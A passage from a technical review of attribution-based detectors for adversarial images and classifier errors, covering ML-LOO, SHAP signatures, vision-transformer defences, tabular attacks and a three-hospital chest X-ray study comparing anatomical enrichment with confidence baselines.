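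Yang and colleagues found that this version fails when an attack makes the classifier confident in the wrong class. The reason becomes clear in a two-class problem. Let $m$ be the margin between the logits, so that $p=1/(1+e^{-m})$, and suppose that masking feature $i$ lowers the margin by a small amount $\delta_i$. Then

$$\phi_i\approx p(1-p)\,\delta_i,\qquad \mathrm{IQR}(\phi)\approx p(1-p)\,\mathrm{IQR}(\delta)$$

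The score is $p(1-p)$, which depends only on confidence, multiplied by the spread of the effects on the margin. The confidence factor is 0.197 at a margin of 1, 0.0066 at a margin of 5 and 0.00005 at a margin of 10. If two images are equally sensitive to masking, one with a margin of 1 can therefore score about thirty times higher than one with a margin of 5.

The basic C&W attack looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, so it tends to leave a small margin, while most correctly classified photographs have a large one. The interquartile range may therefore separate the two groups largely through $p(1-p)$, which a confidence baseline can compute from a single run of the classifier. When the attack produces a large margin, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero, and the adversarial image looks as safe as an ordinary one.

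The full method adds attributions for neurons in the middle layers. Yang and colleagues reasoned that an adversarial image starts out almost identical to its original and departs from it gradually, layer by layer. The middle of the network may therefore still show uncertainty that has disappeared from the output. For a neuron $n$ with activity $f_n$, the attributions and the final score are

$$\phi_{n,i}=f_n(x)-f_n(x_{(i)}),\qquad s(x)=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_n w_n\,\mathrm{IQR}(\phi_n)\Big)$$

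The masked runs already produce the activity of every neuron, so the extra attributions require no additional runs. A logistic regression learns the weights $w_n$ from examples of adversarial and unaltered images.

### What ML-LOO detected

Yang and colleagues tested six attacks on three image collections. For each attack, they used 1,000 adversarial images and their originals to train the detectors, and another 1,000 pairs to test them. The three competing detectors mostly use the classifier's internal representation. KD+BU combines the density of training examples around the image with the uncertainty of the output under dropout. LID estimates the number of dimensions in which the representation varies locally, and the Mahalanobis detector measures the representation's distance to the average of each class.

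The table gives AUROCs for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. For the last column, the researchers trained ML-LOO only on C&W images.

| Attack | KD+BU | LID | Mahalanobis | ML-LOO | ML-LOO trained on C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 0.623 | 0.990 | 0.962 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| DeepFool | 0.618 | 0.990 | 0.981 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Boundary | 0.676 | 0.990 | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| JSMA | 0.614 | 0.986 | 0.941 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
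| PGD | 0.834 | 0.970 | 0.958 | 0.999 | 0.879 |
| FGSM | 0.673 | 0.972 | 0.770 | 0.997 | 0.796 |

ML-LOO's seemingly tiny lead over LID on the C&W attack matters at low false-alarm rates. When 1% of unaltered images were flagged, ML-LOO caught 86% of the C&W images, compared with 57% for the Mahalanobis detector and 55% for LID. However, a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a high detection rate when false alarms are this rare. On CIFAR-100 with a DenseNet, ML-LOO had an AUROC of 0.958 for the same attack but caught only 7% of the C&W images at the same false-alarm rate.

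Another experiment comes closer to measuring what attributions add to confidence. Yang and colleagues varied the strength of the C&W attack so that the adversarial images had roughly the same range of confidence as the originals, which should give the softmax probability an AUROC near 0.5. ML-LOO still reached 0.840, against 0.649 for LID, 0.640 for the Mahalanobis detector and 0.620 for KD+BU. Variation in the attributions of middle-layer neurons therefore seems to contain evidence of an attack that confidence lacks. A detector trained directly on the activity of those neurons might find the same evidence without the 3,072 masked runs, but Yang and colleagues did not test one.

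The detector trained on this mixture had an AUROC of 0.988 on high-confidence C&W images but only 0.711 on low-confidence ones. A version trained specifically on low-confidence images had reached 0.995 on them. Perhaps the two groups shift the interquartile ranges in opposite directions. A logistic regression has one weight per neuron, so it can't flag both unusually high and unusually low values of the same range.

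### SHAP values as signatures

Fidel and colleagues computed SHAP values for the neurons in the classifier's last hidden layer instead of for the pixels. Their CIFAR-10 network has 64 of these neurons and ten classes, which gives 640 SHAP values per image. They trained a small network on these "signatures" to recognise adversarial images. It had an AUROC of 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on handwritten digits.

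The SHAP step may have contributed little. Only one linear layer separates these neurons from the logits, so a neuron's ten SHAP values are its activity minus the average, multiplied by ten fixed weights. The 640 values therefore contain no more information than the 64 activities, and summing them by class gives the logits, up to constants. (If the SHAP values explain the softmax probabilities instead, the sums give those probabilities.) The natural controls are a detector trained on the 64 activities and one trained on the ten logits. Fidel and colleagues list published results for seven earlier detectors but did not run any competing detector on their own data.

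Saito and Wang (2019), in *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks*, report even higher figures for ImageNet photographs. They computed SHAP values for the pixels of 10,000 pairs of clean and adversarial images, using a method based on integrated gradients, and held out a fifth of the data for testing. A random forest trained on the SHAP values was 99.81% accurate when the attack was designed to produce any wrong class and 99.87% accurate when it was designed to produce the second most likely class. A logistic regression was about 99.2% accurate in both cases.

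In the pair of images Saito and Wang show, the classifier was 99.00% confident in "African elephant" for the clean image and 99.21% confident in "ping-pong ball" for the altered one, so confidence would not have exposed that attack. But one example can't show how well confidence detects attacks overall, and the study doesn't compare its detector with any other. All the adversarial images came from one family of attacks at a single strength, so the random forest may have learned to recognise that particular alteration. A detector trained on the pixels might do that just as well.

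Saito and Wang found that the SHAP values of adversarial images were smaller than those of clean images. Yang and colleagues found the opposite for leave-one-out attributions, which varied more in adversarial images. The two studies used different attribution methods, networks and attacks, so the findings don't contradict each other, but a rule such as "flag widely spread attributions" may not work for a new attack or attribution method.

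### Transformers

More recent work on images concerns vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and use attention weights to combine information from them. These networks usually take images of at least 224 by 224 pixels. In *ViTGuard*, Sun, Nwodo and colleagues (2024) consider ML-LOO impractical for these networks because it would need more than 150,000 runs per image.

ViTGuard hides some patches of the image, and a second network reconstructs them from the rest. The classifier, a vision transformer, then processes both the original and the reconstruction. One detector measures how much the attention map changes between the two. Another measures the change in the class token, an internal summary from which the classifier makes its final prediction. Each detector flags an image if the change it measures exceeds a threshold, set so that it flags 1% or 5% of unaltered images. The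 reconstruction network trains only on unaltered images, so ViTGuard doesn't need examples of an attack to detect it.

Sun and colleagues tested nine attacks on three image collections and reported AUROCs at or close to 1 for the better of the two detectors. They compared ViTGuard with seven existing methods. Their survey of such methods includes feature squeezing, LID and several others that use internal representations, but not softmax probability, margin or a detector trained on logits. ViTGuard already runs the classifier on both images, so it would be easy to add the change in softmax probability between them as a baseline and test whether the attention map is more informative than the output.

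In *Protego*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a detector with a single linear layer on class-token features, and its AUROC was above 0.95 for each of six attacks. *Protego* uses attention maps only to illustrate the effects of an attack, so its results aren't evidence that attributions help detect adversarial inputs. The paper compares the detector with one earlier detector, and neither this comparison nor the review of earlier methods includes softmax probability, margin or a detector trained on logits.

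The study also illustrates how detecting alterations differs from detecting errors. One of its transformers classified 79% of images correctly before the C&W attack and 51% after it. If the test included all the attacked images, a detector that flagged every one would be right about the alterations, but about half of its flags would be on correct predictions.

### Tables

An alteration to a table has to keep the columns consistent, so anyone who changes a patient's weight must also change the body mass index. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to measure how conspicuous such alterations are by comparing each record with unaltered records of its predicted class. A loan application with an inflated income may look ordinary among all applications but odd among the approved ones.

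The method makes this comparison once with the record's original values and once with its SHAP values, so it includes a raw-input control. The study doesn't compare either version with the softmax probability, the margin or a detector trained on the model's raw scores. The margin would be an especially relevant baseline because two of the seven attacks keep the altered record as close to the original as possible, which probably leaves it near the decision threshold.

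Itzhakev and colleagues applied the method to four tree-based models and three datasets covering hateful Twitter users, intensive-care patients and video quality. They found that the attacks differed in how much effort they took and how well the altered records blended in.

### Attacks the detector has not seen

A detector trained on one attack may fail on a stronger or weaker version of it. In a 2018 study of saliency, Zhang and colleagues trained separate detectors on four strengths of the FGSM attack on CIFAR-10. The detector trained on the strongest version was 100% accurate on that version but only 58% accurate on the weakest, little better than guessing. The detector trained on the weakest version was more consistent, with 89% accuracy on the weakest and 91% on the strongest. One would expect this if the detectors had learned to recognise an alteration of a certain size.

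ML-LOO shows a similar pattern across kinds of attack. After training on C&W images, it detected DeepFool, Boundary and JSMA images almost perfectly. These attacks also search for small changes. Its AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.879 on PGD and from 0.997 to 0.796 on FGSM, which can change every pixel by up to a fixed amount. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught only 4% of the FGSM images, compared with 82% after training on that attack.

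SHAP signatures did better on this kind of test. Fidel and colleagues left out one attack at a time during training and tested the detector on the missing one. The overall AUROC was 0.965 on CIFAR-10 and 0.973 on handwritten digits, about the same as for familiar attacks. However, they treated versions of the same attack as separate attacks if they used different measures of the alteration's size, so the training data could still contain close variants of the missing attack.

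More generally, good results against a fixed set of attacks do not carry over to an attacker who knows the detector.

### The missing confidence baseline

None of the six image studies from 2017 to 2019 compares its detector with softmax probability, margin or a detector trained on logits. The closest baselines in these studies are feature squeezing, which compares the classifier's predictions before and after simplifying the image, and the part of KD+BU that measures uncertainty under dropout.

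Softmax probability detects some attacks well, but for others it tends to be higher on adversarial inputs than on clean ones, as in the tests of Introspection-Net. Such a ranking is still useful, since an AUROC of 0.144 becomes 0.856 if the detector flags high confidence instead of low. Most of the attribution detectors could learn the right direction from examples of each attack, so a fair comparison should also let the confidence baseline learn it from those examples.

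A detector trained on all the logits, such as Introspection-Net, can do better still because it can learn combinations of scores that are unusual for unaltered images. Running one on the same images as ML-LOO would show which is better. The first of ML-LOO's 3,073 runs already produces the logits.

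## Adding attributions to confidence: a test across three hospital sites

Wu, Li and colleagues combined explanation size with confidence but did not measure the gain over confidence alone. Chapagai and colleagues measured it on the ordinary errors of two chest X-ray classifiers. They fitted their detectors at the hospital that supplied the training images, then tested them there and at other hospitals. Like those other hospitals, a hospital that buys such software receives a detector that someone else has fitted.

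### Two classifiers at three sites

The classifiers are a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), both trained on NIH X-rays. Each network classifies several findings, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung, as present or absent. Each of these classifications counts as one decision, for a total of 303,768 test decisions per network. In this study, a "flag" is a decision that a finding is present.

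| | NIH, Maryland | Stanford (CheXpert data) | Two hospitals in Hanoi (VinDr-CXR data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 21,834 | 720 | 3,000 |
| Findings with labels | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Decisions per network | 262,008 | 5,760 | 36,000 |
| Source of the labels | Software that read the medical reports | Consensus of three or five radiologists | Consensus of five radiologists |
| Flags, convolutional network | 19,862 (64% wrong) | 480 (47% wrong) | 1,160 (57% wrong) |
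| Flags, transformer | 20,214 (66% wrong) | 679 (49% wrong) | 1,502 (63% wrong) |

The NIH patients in the fitting set contributed about 10,000 flags per network, more than 6,000 of them wrong, so the detectors had plenty of errors to learn from.

The classifiers still ranked patients well at the new sites. The convolutional network's own AUROC, averaged over the findings each pair of sites shared, fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. The thresholds for "yes" transferred much less well. At Stanford, the convolutional network flagged only one of 121 cases of edema (fluid in the lungs), compared with 42% of cases at NIH.

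Chapagai and colleagues specified three hypotheses before the analysis, which kept them from picking out whichever comparisons happened to succeed:

1. Attributions for the same finding are less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital.
2. Attributions for wrong flags are less concentrated on the chest than those for correct flags.
3. Adding this concentration to confidence improves error detection at new hospitals.

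### Anatomical enrichment

If a classifier bases a diagnosis on a marker in the corner of an X-ray, some of the attribution should lie outside the chest, which lowers anatomical enrichment. In its formula, $L(u)$ is the positive attribution at pixel $u$, $\Omega$ the whole image and $R$ the chest region:

$$E=\frac{\sum_{u\in R}L(u)\,\big/\,\sum_{u\in\Omega}L(u)}{|R|\,/\,|\Omega|}$$

If the chest covers half of the image and receives 80% of the attribution, enrichment is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Attribution spread evenly over the image gives an enrichment of 1.

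Dividing by the area only partly corrects for differences in how hospitals frame the chest. An evenly spread map gives 1 whatever the framing, but a map that lies entirely inside the chest gives 2 when the chest fills half the image and 1.67 when it fills 60%. Small differences in enrichment between hospitals may therefore come from the framing.

The region $R$ covers the lungs, the heart and the space between them, plus a narrow border. On average, it contains 96% to 99% of the area that radiologists marked as abnormal. Enrichment can therefore reveal when a classifier relies on pixels outside the chest, but not when it relies on the wrong part of a lung.

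### The two detectors

Both detectors use the margin, which compares the classifier's probability $\bar p$, averaged over the X-ray and its mirror image, with the threshold $t$ for that finding:

$$m=\ln\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}-\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

With a threshold of 0.3, a probability of 0.6 gives a margin of 0.41 + 0.85 ≈ 1.25, so the classifier flags the finding. A probability of 0.1 gives −1.35, so it doesn't. The confidence baseline is a logistic model that uses the size of the margin, $|m|$, and the gap between the probabilities for the X-ray and its mirror image. The second detector adds enrichment as a third feature. Chapagai and colleagues put all three features on a common scale, fitted the weights on NIH data, and used the same weights at every site.

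### Enrichment by itself

The table gives each score's error-detection AUROC for flags. The NIH figures come from the half of the test patients not used for fitting.

| Network and site | Margin | Mirror-image agreement | Enrichment (Grad-CAM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, NIH | 0.646 | 0.549 | 0.484 |
| Convolutional, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.616 | 0.487 |
| Convolutional, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.489 | 0.618 |
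| Transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.579 | 0.524 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.612 | 0.536 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.550 | 0.522 |

Enrichment was close to chance at finding errors in five of the six rows. It clearly helped only for the convolutional network in Hanoi, where the margin still worked better.

One reason is that the convolutional network rarely relied on areas outside the chest. Fewer than 3% of its flags had an enrichment below 1, and the median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site for both correct and wrong flags. A false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that resembles the finding, so the attribution map covers the chest whether the flag is correct or wrong.

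The margin was a modest but useful detector. In Hanoi, 57% of the convolutional network's flags were wrong. Keeping only the half with the largest margins reduced this to 42%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it to 50%. At NIH, selecting by enrichment raised the share of wrong flags from 64% to 65%.

Chapagai and colleagues also computed enrichment from LIME and SHAP on up to 500 X-rays per site. For the convolutional network, the AUROC rose from 0.496 at NIH to 0.600 in Hanoi for LIME enrichment and from 0.454 to 0.556 for SHAP enrichment. The choice of Grad-CAM therefore does not explain the difference between NIH and Hanoi. For the transformer, both AUROCs stayed between 0.470 and 0.544 at every site.

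### The gain over confidence

The next table compares the two detectors on flags. The last column gives 95% intervals for the change in AUROC.

| Network and site | Without enrichment | With enrichment | Change | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, NIH | 0.646 | 0.648 | +0.0022 | −0.0011 to 0.0052 |
| Convolutional, Stanford | 0.625 | 0.616 | −0.0087 | −0.0205 to 0.0044 |
| Convolutional, Hanoi | 0.669 | 0.646 | −0.0233 | −0.0315 to −0.0155 |
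| Transformer, NIH | 0.661 | 0.661 | +0.0002 | −0.0023 to 0.0024 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.664 | 0.668 | +0.0048 | −0.0004 to 0.0104 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.676 | 0.678 | +0.0017 | −0.0037 to 0.0068 |

The best result, +0.0048, means that about five more pairs in every thousand had the correct flag ranked above the wrong one. The intervals for all four positive changes include zero. The highest upper limit is 0.0104, so the results exclude gains above 0.011 for this detector at all three sites. The area under the risk-coverage curve also improved little for the transformer, by at most 0.004, and it got worse for the convolutional network in Hanoi, from 0.415 to 0.427.

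Enrichment failed mainly because wrong and correct flags had similar enrichment values. Overlap with confidence doesn't explain the failure, since the rank correlation between enrichment and margin among flags was at most 0.15 in absolute value.

The mirror-image comparison did not transfer reliably either. For the convolutional network in Hanoi, the margin alone had an AUROC of 0.685, compared with 0.669 for the full confidence baseline. A hospital might therefore do best with the simplest detector.

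### Why the relation reversed

At NIH, among flags with similar margins and mirror-image gaps, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong. The detector for the convolutional network therefore gave enrichment a weight of −0.071, so an increase of one standard deviation in enrichment lowers the predicted odds that a flag is correct by 7%. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more often correct, and a detector fitted there gave enrichment a weight of +0.348, so the same increase raises the predicted odds by 42%. The NIH detector therefore lowered the
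scores of Hanoi flags with more concentrated maps, although these were more often correct.

Much of this reversal probably comes from case mix, meaning which findings the classifier flags and how often its flags for each finding are wrong. The invented example below has two findings, one of which is infiltration, a loose term for hazy patches in the lung.

| Finding | Enrichment of every flag | Training site: right, wrong | New site: right, wrong |
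|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 1.9 | 30, 70 | 70, 30 |
| Infiltration | 1.4 | 40, 60 | 30, 70 |
| AUROC of enrichment, both findings together | | 0.445 | 0.700 |

Within each finding, enrichment is the same for right and wrong flags, so it can't be used to distinguish them. It seems informative when the findings are pooled only because it indicates which finding the classifier flagged. The direction of the pooled relationship between enrichment and error changes because the findings' error rates do.

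The real data show a similar pattern. At NIH, the convolutional network's flags had a median enrichment of 1.94 for enlarged hearts and 1.44 for infiltration. About 18% of the NIH X-rays were labeled with infiltration, but only 2% of those in Hanoi were. The network flagged infiltration on 195 Hanoi X-rays, but only 58 in the whole set had that label, so at least 137 of these flags were wrong. They tended to have low enrichment, which made high enrichment look like a sign of a correct flag.

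Chapagai and colleagues tested this by examining each finding separately. For the convolutional network, the median AUROC of enrichment within a finding was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, much closer together than the pooled values of 0.484 and 0.618. Across both networks and all sites, enrichment did better than chance in only 3 of the 43 combinations with enough flags to test, compared with 32 for the margin.

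Differences in the images may also have contributed. All the Hanoi X-rays were taken from behind the patient, while 38% of those at NIH were taken from the front.

Labels from the new hospital corrected the direction but did not produce a clear gain. When the researchers refitted both detectors in Hanoi, adding enrichment raised the convolutional network's AUROC for flags by 0.0091 (interval −0.0080 to 0.0240). This is weaker evidence against a gain than the NIH result. Two normally distributed scores with equal spread and AUROCs of 0.685 and 0.618 should together reach about 0.715 if they are unrelated, or 0.703 if their correlation is 0.15. The latter would be a gain of 0.018 over the margin alone, which the Hanoi data cannot exclude.

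### Missed findings

Attributions performed better on decisions that a finding was absent, where an error is a missed finding. The convolutional network's maps were more concentrated on the chest for missed findings than for truly absent ones. Treating low enrichment as the sign of a correct decision gave AUROCs of 0.649 at NIH, 0.700 at Stanford and 0.779 in Hanoi.

These errors often occur when the classifier finds evidence of disease but not enough to reach the threshold. The margin is small in such cases, so it detects many of the same errors, with AUROCs of 0.830, 0.697 and 0.842. Here enrichment and margin overlap, with rank correlations between −0.36 and −0.50. With the weights fitted at NIH, adding enrichment improved the AUROC by at most 0.0018 for the convolutional network and 0.0076 for the transformer.

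Refitting with local labels produced larger gains in three cases:

| Network and site | Gain for missed findings | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, Stanford | +0.030 | 0.020 to 0.041 |
| Transformer, Stanford | +0.052 | 0.028 to 0.078 |
| Convolutional, Hanoi | +0.024 | 0.018 to 0.029 |

These are the clearest gains from attributions in the study, although the researchers added the refitting later as an exploratory analysis. For the convolutional network, enrichment received a weight of −0.50 at Stanford and −0.71 in Hanoi, compared with −0.01 at NIH. A detector fitted only at NIH would therefore have made almost no use of enrichment.

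The gains at Stanford may partly reflect poor thresholds. The convolutional network missed 595 findings there, and about 310 of them were edema or enlarged hearts, for which the NIH thresholds were far too high. Flags for enlarged hearts had the most concentrated maps at NIH. If the maps for missed enlarged hearts were also the most concentrated, high enrichment may simply have indicated an enlarged heart, which the network often missed at Stanford. A confidence baseline that took the type of finding into account could make the same correction, but the study did not include one.

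Hospitals could also use local labels to set new thresholds, which would prevent many of these errors instead of detecting them afterwards. Chapagai and colleagues consider this and refitting the confidence scores better uses of the labels.

### One summary and noisy labels

The study tested only one summary of each map. A score based on the exact position of the attribution, or on disagreement between attribution methods, might do better. The methods disagreed a great deal. For the convolutional network, enrichment from LIME had rank correlations of only 0.06 to 0.45 with enrichment from Grad-CAM and SHAP. The study did not test whether the methods disagreed more on wrong flags.

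The combined detectors also used only Grad-CAM, which worked poorly on the transformer. Grad-CAM's enrichment had rank correlations of just 0.08 to 0.22 with the enrichment from LIME and SHAP, and the study included no attribution methods designed for transformers. The null result for the transformer is therefore mainly evidence against Grad-CAM.

More precise localisation would not necessarily improve a detector that already uses confidence. Chapagai and colleagues compared the peak of each Grad-CAM map with radiologists' outlines of 520 findings at Stanford. The peak fell inside the outline for 58% of findings with the convolutional network and 38% with the transformer, compared with 89% for points marked by other radiologists. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) found that Grad-CAM located findings better when the classifier was more confident, so a detector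 that rewarded good localisation would partly repeat the confidence score. The same study found that Grad-CAM fell furthest short of radiologists on findings that were small or had complex shapes, so poor localisation may indicate a small finding instead of an error.

The NIH labels are another weakness. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that neither the medical reports nor the software that extracted the labels is public, so outside researchers can't check the software against the reports. Some of the NIH "false alarms" are probably real findings that the labels missed, and their maps would look like those of correct flags. This makes enrichment look less informative than it is. But the margin still detected errors when evaluated with the same labels, and enrichment also failed to improve the detection of wrong flags at the two sites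 where radiologists supplied the labels.

### Other chest X-ray studies from 2026

In *Explainable AI for Chest X-Ray Diagnostics*, Ademola and Bodhani (2026) combined explanation quality with confidence to decide which cases to leave to a human. According to Chapagai and colleagues, the study used one dataset and reported marginal gains. Those gains are consistent with the small changes at NIH, but one dataset is not enough to tell whether a gain would hold at another hospital.

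Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, examined 1,528 integrated-gradients maps from three networks on the VinDr-CXR data. They compared the maps with boxes that radiologists had drawn around abnormal areas. The overlap was modest even for correct predictions. When a network predicted the wrong finding, its map still concentrated on real abnormalities more than expected by chance.

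A map can therefore locate a disease correctly while the classifier mislabels it. If a network mistakes one kind of lung shadow for another, a detector that accepts predictions when their maps cover abnormal areas will accept the error. Zain and colleagues also divided missed findings into "attentive" and "blind" errors. For one transformer, 51% of the misses were attentive, including every missed enlarged heart. These attentive errors resemble the near misses at Stanford and Hanoi, where maps concentrated on the chest even though the classifier's prediction was negative.

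Mamun, Khansur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured the share of attribution that fell inside the lungs when a classifier was applied to new data. According to Chapagai and colleagues, this share stayed largely stable while the classifier's calibration got worse. A hospital that monitored only the attribution maps could therefore have missed that the classifier's probabilities had become less reliable.

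### A changed population is not an individual error

Attributions can still help to detect that a classifier is receiving different data. Mougan and colleagues look for explanation shift, a change in the distribution of the attributions, in four steps:

1. Compute SHAP values for a batch of new inputs and for old inputs that the original model did not train on.
2. Mark each set of SHAP values as old or new.
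3. Train a second model to predict this mark from the SHAP values.
4. Measure its AUROC on further examples. A value near 0.5 means that it found no difference.

Testing SHAP values can reveal changes in the data that don't show up in any single column. In one experiment, a model had learned to predict the product of two features, and the researchers raised the correlation between these features from 0 to 0.2. Each feature kept the same distribution, so separate tests of the two columns found nothing, but tests of the SHAP values detected the change easily. The method can also help explain a change. For a model of incomes trained on Californian data from 2014, the attributions differed most in Puerto Rico in 2018, mainly because of place of birth.

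Simpler monitors sometimes do as well as those based on SHAP values. When Mougan and colleagues gradually added people from a new ethnic group to the data, the shift in SHAP values had a correlation of 0.98 with the group's share, compared with 0.99 for a standard test on the input columns. In an experiment like the one with correlated features, the column test's correlation was only 0.01, but a measure based on the model's predictions reached 0.97, compared with 0.99 for SHAP values.

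None of these methods can identify individual errors, because they learn from labels that say whether an example is old or new, not whether the classifier got it right. If a new hospital's X-rays all have an unusual border that affects the attributions, the second model may recognise every one of them as new, even if the classifier gets them all right.

Errors can also increase without any explanation shift, for instance if loan applicants with the same incomes and savings default more often in a recession. Mougan and colleagues give a linear example of this problem, called concept shift, and conclude that detecting it requires labels for the new data.

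On the chest X-rays, the transformer's median enrichment for flags rose from 0.99 at NIH to 1.20 at Stanford, yet the share of flags that were wrong fell from 66% to 49%. Part of the rise probably comes from infiltration, which made up about a quarter of the NIH flags and had very low enrichment, but was not labeled at Stanford. For the convolutional network, median enrichment was almost the same at NIH (1.60) and in Hanoi (1.59), so a monitor that tracked the median would have missed that the relation between enrichment and errors had reversed.
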